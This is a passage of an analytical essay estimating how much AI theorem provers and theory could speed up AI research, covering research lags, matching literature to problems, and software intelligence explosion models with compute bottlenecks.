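The audits and growth studies found an average delay of roughly 20 years for basic research. The measured delay between a paper and a patent that cites it directly is 6.66 years. One year is an optimistic guess for a company that proves its own theorems and trains its own models.

Suppose an ordinary year's theorems would eventually find ten uses in AI. With an average wait of 20 years, about 1.4 of those uses would come within three years. If AI produced a hundred times as many theorems, about 139 uses would come within three years, far more than the ten an ordinary year's theorems would ever find. On these assumptions, long lags don't stop AI provers from mattering.

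These assumptions overstate early use. They imply that a theorem is most likely to be first used on its first day, but somebody has to read it, write a program and test it first. If those steps take at least two years and the average wait is still 20, the share of theorems used within three years falls from 14% to 5%. If the steps take at least three years, the share falls to zero.

The percentages also exclude theorems that never find a use. If only 1% of theorems ever find one, 14% of the useful theorems is 0.14% of all theorems. A hundredfold rise in theorems would bring a hundredfold rise in uses only if the new theorems were as likely to be useful as the old ones.

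There are reasons to doubt that. Litt (2026) points out in *The End of Mathematics* that AI systems and the people using them often solve the same problems. Three groups proved a conjecture of Uriel Feige's almost simultaneously and in very similar ways, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's recent results. AI may also succeed most often where people have tried least. In *Terence Tao*, an interview by Patel from early 2026, Tao says that AI had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 Erdős problems, and that almost all of the 50 had practically no literature. If engineers had badly needed an answer to one of these problems, somebody would probably have written about it.

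Suppose the number of uses grows only with the square root of the number of theorems, and the first use takes at least two years. A hundred times as many theorems would then yield about 5 early uses in AI instead of 139. That is still ten times what the ordinary output would have yielded in the same period, but these two modest changes to the assumptions cut the estimate by a factor of 26. Nobody has measured how the number of uses grows, or how long the first use takes, for theorems proved by AI.

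### Matching old mathematics to new problems

AI could speed up matching without proving anything new, because it can search centuries of existing mathematics. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, calls the unused value of connections within that literature "the Overhang" in *The fall of the theorem economy*, and expects it to be gigantic. He estimates that a professional mathematician has typically read a few hundred papers out of millions, or less than 0.1%.

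A rough calculation suggests how much people could be missing. If a mathematician reads 0.1% of all papers at random, the chance that they have read both papers in a given pair is one in a million. Even with 100,000 such mathematicians, no one would have read both papers in about nine pairs out of ten. Real mathematicians read mostly within their own fields, so they cover pairs of closely related papers much better than this and pairs of distantly related papers much worse.

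Most of the missing connections are worthless. Three million papers form about 4.5 trillion pairs, so checking them all at a cent per comparison would cost $45 billion. An AI company with a definite problem would only need to compare that problem with each paper, which would cost $30,000.

People have often found valuable connections between fields by luck. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel discusses an example with Sanderson, who created the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery was studying the gaps between the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis when he happened to talk to the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson recognised Montgomery's formula from random matrices, which physicists use to describe the energy levels of atomic nuclei. An AI that knows both subjects doesn't need such a conversation, and Sanderson expects many more of these "lightning bolts" over the next few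 years.

Bessis likewise invented a concept that made it possible to prove a classical conjecture, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance while he was still working the concept out.

When Patel asked Tao what would happen if someone applied every known technique to every open problem, Tao said we don't have the data to answer fully. He said that in papers that reach the top journals, existing methods usually handle about 80% of the problem and the rest needs something new. He put the success rate of AI tools on any given Erdős problem at 1% or 2%. In October, OpenAI's model answered more than 9% of a different, larger collection, so AI seems able to solve more of these problems than it could at the start of the year.

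The matches that matter for technology are between a theorem and a practical problem. AI could plausibly have made some of these matches years earlier, including the one behind the attack on SIDH. It would have helped less with Gallager's codes, because specialists already knew about them.

A proposed match also needs testing. Tao thinks that AI has made ideas take almost no effort to produce, and that the bottleneck is now working out which ones are good. Scientists can reach a consensus on a single paper in a few years, but not on a thousand new papers a day.

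Testing can take much longer when the idea is a new concept. Patel suggests that it took about a hundred years to establish that group theory, the study of symmetry, was worth having. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that solving a polynomial equation is related to what happens to certain expressions when you swap their variables. For example, no swap changes the value of a + b + c + d, but some swaps change the value of a + b × c + d. About fifty years later, Niels Abel and Galois built on this idea, but the French academy rejected Galois's papers.

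AI developers can test most matches faster because they can train a model and see whether it improves. Concepts that might reorganise the whole subject are harder to test this way, since their benefits may come from work nobody has thought of yet.

### Questions, concepts and unread papers

The four stages begin with an open question, so they leave out the time it takes to think of one. Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, imagines a machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond. If it worked through all possible statements, the stars would burn out before it got to most of the interesting ones. The stars could last about 100 trillion years, and in that time the machine could deal with some 3 × 10²⁷ statements. An alphabet of 100 symbols gives more strings than that at a length of just 14 symbols.

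Ord thinks the greatest advances have come from new fields, which gave people the concepts to ask new questions. Nothing fundamental prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory, and someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon. Ord expects returns within a field to diminish after its first few decades.

Bessis makes the same point about one of his own best theorems. It was straightforward to state and prove, but he found it hard to sense that something like it should exist and to find the concepts that made it easy to express. If a stage like that took 30 years and came before the illustrative path above, making proof instant would shorten the total from 70 years to 65.

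This is a strong objection to expecting provers alone to revolutionize mathematics, but it is weaker for AI research, where developers already have many precise questions, such as which learning rate to use. Ord also accepts that AI may learn to ask good questions, perhaps very soon.

Bessis also worries that proofs nobody understands add little for others to build on. Early in 2026 the start-up Math Inc produced a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's prizewinning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It was 200,000 lines long and had no clear definitions for others to reuse, so Mathlib's maintainers were reluctant to absorb it. But an engineer who only needs to know that a statement is true can still use such a result, and an AI can search for statements without understanding their proofs, so the loss falls mainly on people who want to extend the theory.

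At an August summit at OpenAI, Litt told a story in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI becomes superhuman at mathematics. He stresses that it isn't a prediction. In the story, universities in 2027 still reward people for papers and solved conjectures, although AI has made both easy to produce. The best career strategy is to let an AI pick conjectures and to publish whatever it proves, and hardly anyone reads the results. By 2028 AI is repairing errors throughout the literature, and from 2029 it builds theories as well, but it is unclear who engages with the work or how anyone trains the next generation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Litt's fear that human expertise in mathematics could be "totally lost".

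Several colleagues have already told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because an AI could complete a paper from a few key ideas. This secrecy hurts matching between people, which often depends on conversations like the one between Montgomery and Dyson. It would do less harm inside an AI company, where the agents can read one another's notes and nobody needs credit to get a university post.

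Making proofs easier to produce could also create uses for them that don't exist yet, such as replacing prototypes with mathematics. A reader suggested this in a reply to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* and called it a Jevons effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because people would find more uses for the engines.

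Another reader gives protein structure prediction as an example of this kind of change. It shows that demand can grow when answers become easy to get, but those systems learned from measured structures and don't produce proofs. Still, the argument exposes a weakness in Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed list of tasks. If proofs become easy enough to produce, developers may replace some of the slow tasks with theory. In AI research, experiments are the most obvious tasks to replace.

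### When AI speeds up its own development

The fastest takeoff forecasts rely on a feedback loop in which AI improves the software behind AI, the better AI does more research, and progress speeds up without new chips. Economists and forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

Whether it happens depends on the returns to research, r. If doubling the total research done so far makes AI software more efficient by r doublings, the loop sustains itself when r is greater than 1. In the simplest model, twice the efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

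2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first took six months, the formula would fit infinitely many into 20.5 months, though in reality some limit would stop them. With r = ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fizzles out.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that the plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1. One of their methods compares growth in efficiency with growth in OpenAI's computing power and staff, and implies an r of about 0.96. But research needs computing power as well as researchers, and in a software explosion only the supply of researchers grows. Correcting for this cuts r by about two-thirds, to 0.32. These figures assume that efficiency triples every year. If it grows ninefold a year, as a newer estimate suggests,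 and computing power and staff grow no faster, the same calculation gives an r of 1.9 before the correction and about 0.6 after it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI must make research for self-improvement to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with an index from Epoch AI, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive, so that doubling efficiency roughly doubles productivity. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration but apparently rising.

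Cunningham and colleagues also explain why progress might come in spurts. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI keeps improving only one. Once that process uses almost none, overall efficiency has doubled and can't rise further until somebody improves the other, which is Amdahl's law again. A process can also have its own limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

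*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on them per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI can't do some tasks at all, the people doing them eventually delay everything else. If AI can do more and more tasks but gets no more efficient, a company spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

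Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough for an explosion. The efficiency estimate has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could easily be too low. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the speed of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

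A takeoff that speeds up research would also shorten the lags. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change of method. If every stage between a theorem and its first use sped up tenfold, a one-year takeoff would contain ten ordinary years of research. With an average lag of 20 ordinary years, 39% of the useful theorems available at the start would find a use before the end, compared with 5% at the old speed. At the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic, the share would be about 10%.

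### Whether experiments hold everything up

If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but no new chips, most of them might be waiting for experiments to finish. How much this slows research depends on how easily thought can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, each can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

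Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates what different values would mean, assuming that the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of AI software progress, compared with now |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

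Epoch AI had pointed out that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, low enough to stop an explosion early. Davidson doubts that this figure applies to AI research, and thinks a value between 0.83 and 1 is most likely. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because people reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI systems might reorganise theirs in weeks. More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

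A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter for progress, and that better software doesn't increase their number. Davidson answers that progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40%, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

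*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as wages and chip prices changed. Using raw computing power as the input gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck. The estimate drops to about zero when the input is experiments near the size of the largest models, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

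The two results differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment on a model of the latest size became more expensive. The data can't show which measure is right. They contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which implies that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. The assumption could distort the results badly if the true ratio changed over the years, but would hardly affect them if the ratio was constant at some other value.

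Epoch AI adds that some innovations pay off only in large models, which would make the bottleneck worse, though it calls the evidence shaky and thinks automated researchers might avoid the problem. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers. They also note that some experiments have to follow others, so even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes.

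Data could run short too. Forethought replies that better software means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data, so an explosion wouldn't depend on ever more data.

### Where a gain in theory would enter

An AI prover would affect Tadepalli's two kinds of progress differently. By proving theorems, it adds to the share of research tasks that AI can do. Suppose that theory makes up 3% of those tasks. With Tadepalli's figures, raising the automated share from 50% to 53% would increase the highest possible pace of research by only 17%. Raising it from 90% to 93% would multiply that pace by 2.5, because the share of tasks left to people, which limits the pace, would fall by 30% rather than 6%. But proof is one of the tasks AI has automated early. The last few per cent are more likely to include choosing what to work on, and Ord sees little evidence that AI can do that.

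A theorem that lets models run on less compute would raise efficiency, which Tadepalli considers the more likely bottleneck. It would save the most time if it came early. If r is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the fifth takes six weeks, so a theorem that replaced the fifth would save a quarter as much time as one that replaced the first.

Theory could also raise r itself. Suppose theory has supplied 3% of AI progress and provers triple that contribution. Overall progress would be 6% faster, which would raise an r of 0.96 to about 1.02. In the model, this turns a fizzle into an explosion, but it would change little within a few years. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 29 months instead of 32.

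Theory would make the most difference if it replaced experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of useful experiments is

x × (computing power for research) / (computing power for the largest model),

where x measures how well small experiments predict large ones. Suppose that a company has a third as much computing power for research as it needs to train its largest model. If only full-size experiments count, x is 1 and the company can't finish even one. If it can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and it can run 333. A theory that did for the design of whole models what Yang's rule does for learning rates would greatly ease the shortage of computing power.

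Davidson mentions an extreme version in which a vast number of AI researchers do a neural network's calculations in their heads, so the experiment needs no chips. This is hopelessly impractical, but it shows that thought can in principle replace computing power completely.

A single theorem of this kind would speed up research, but the speed-up wouldn't sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu point out that a higher but fixed x doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Those conditions would change only if x kept rising as models improved, which would require a steady supply of better theory or better ways to extrapolate from small runs.
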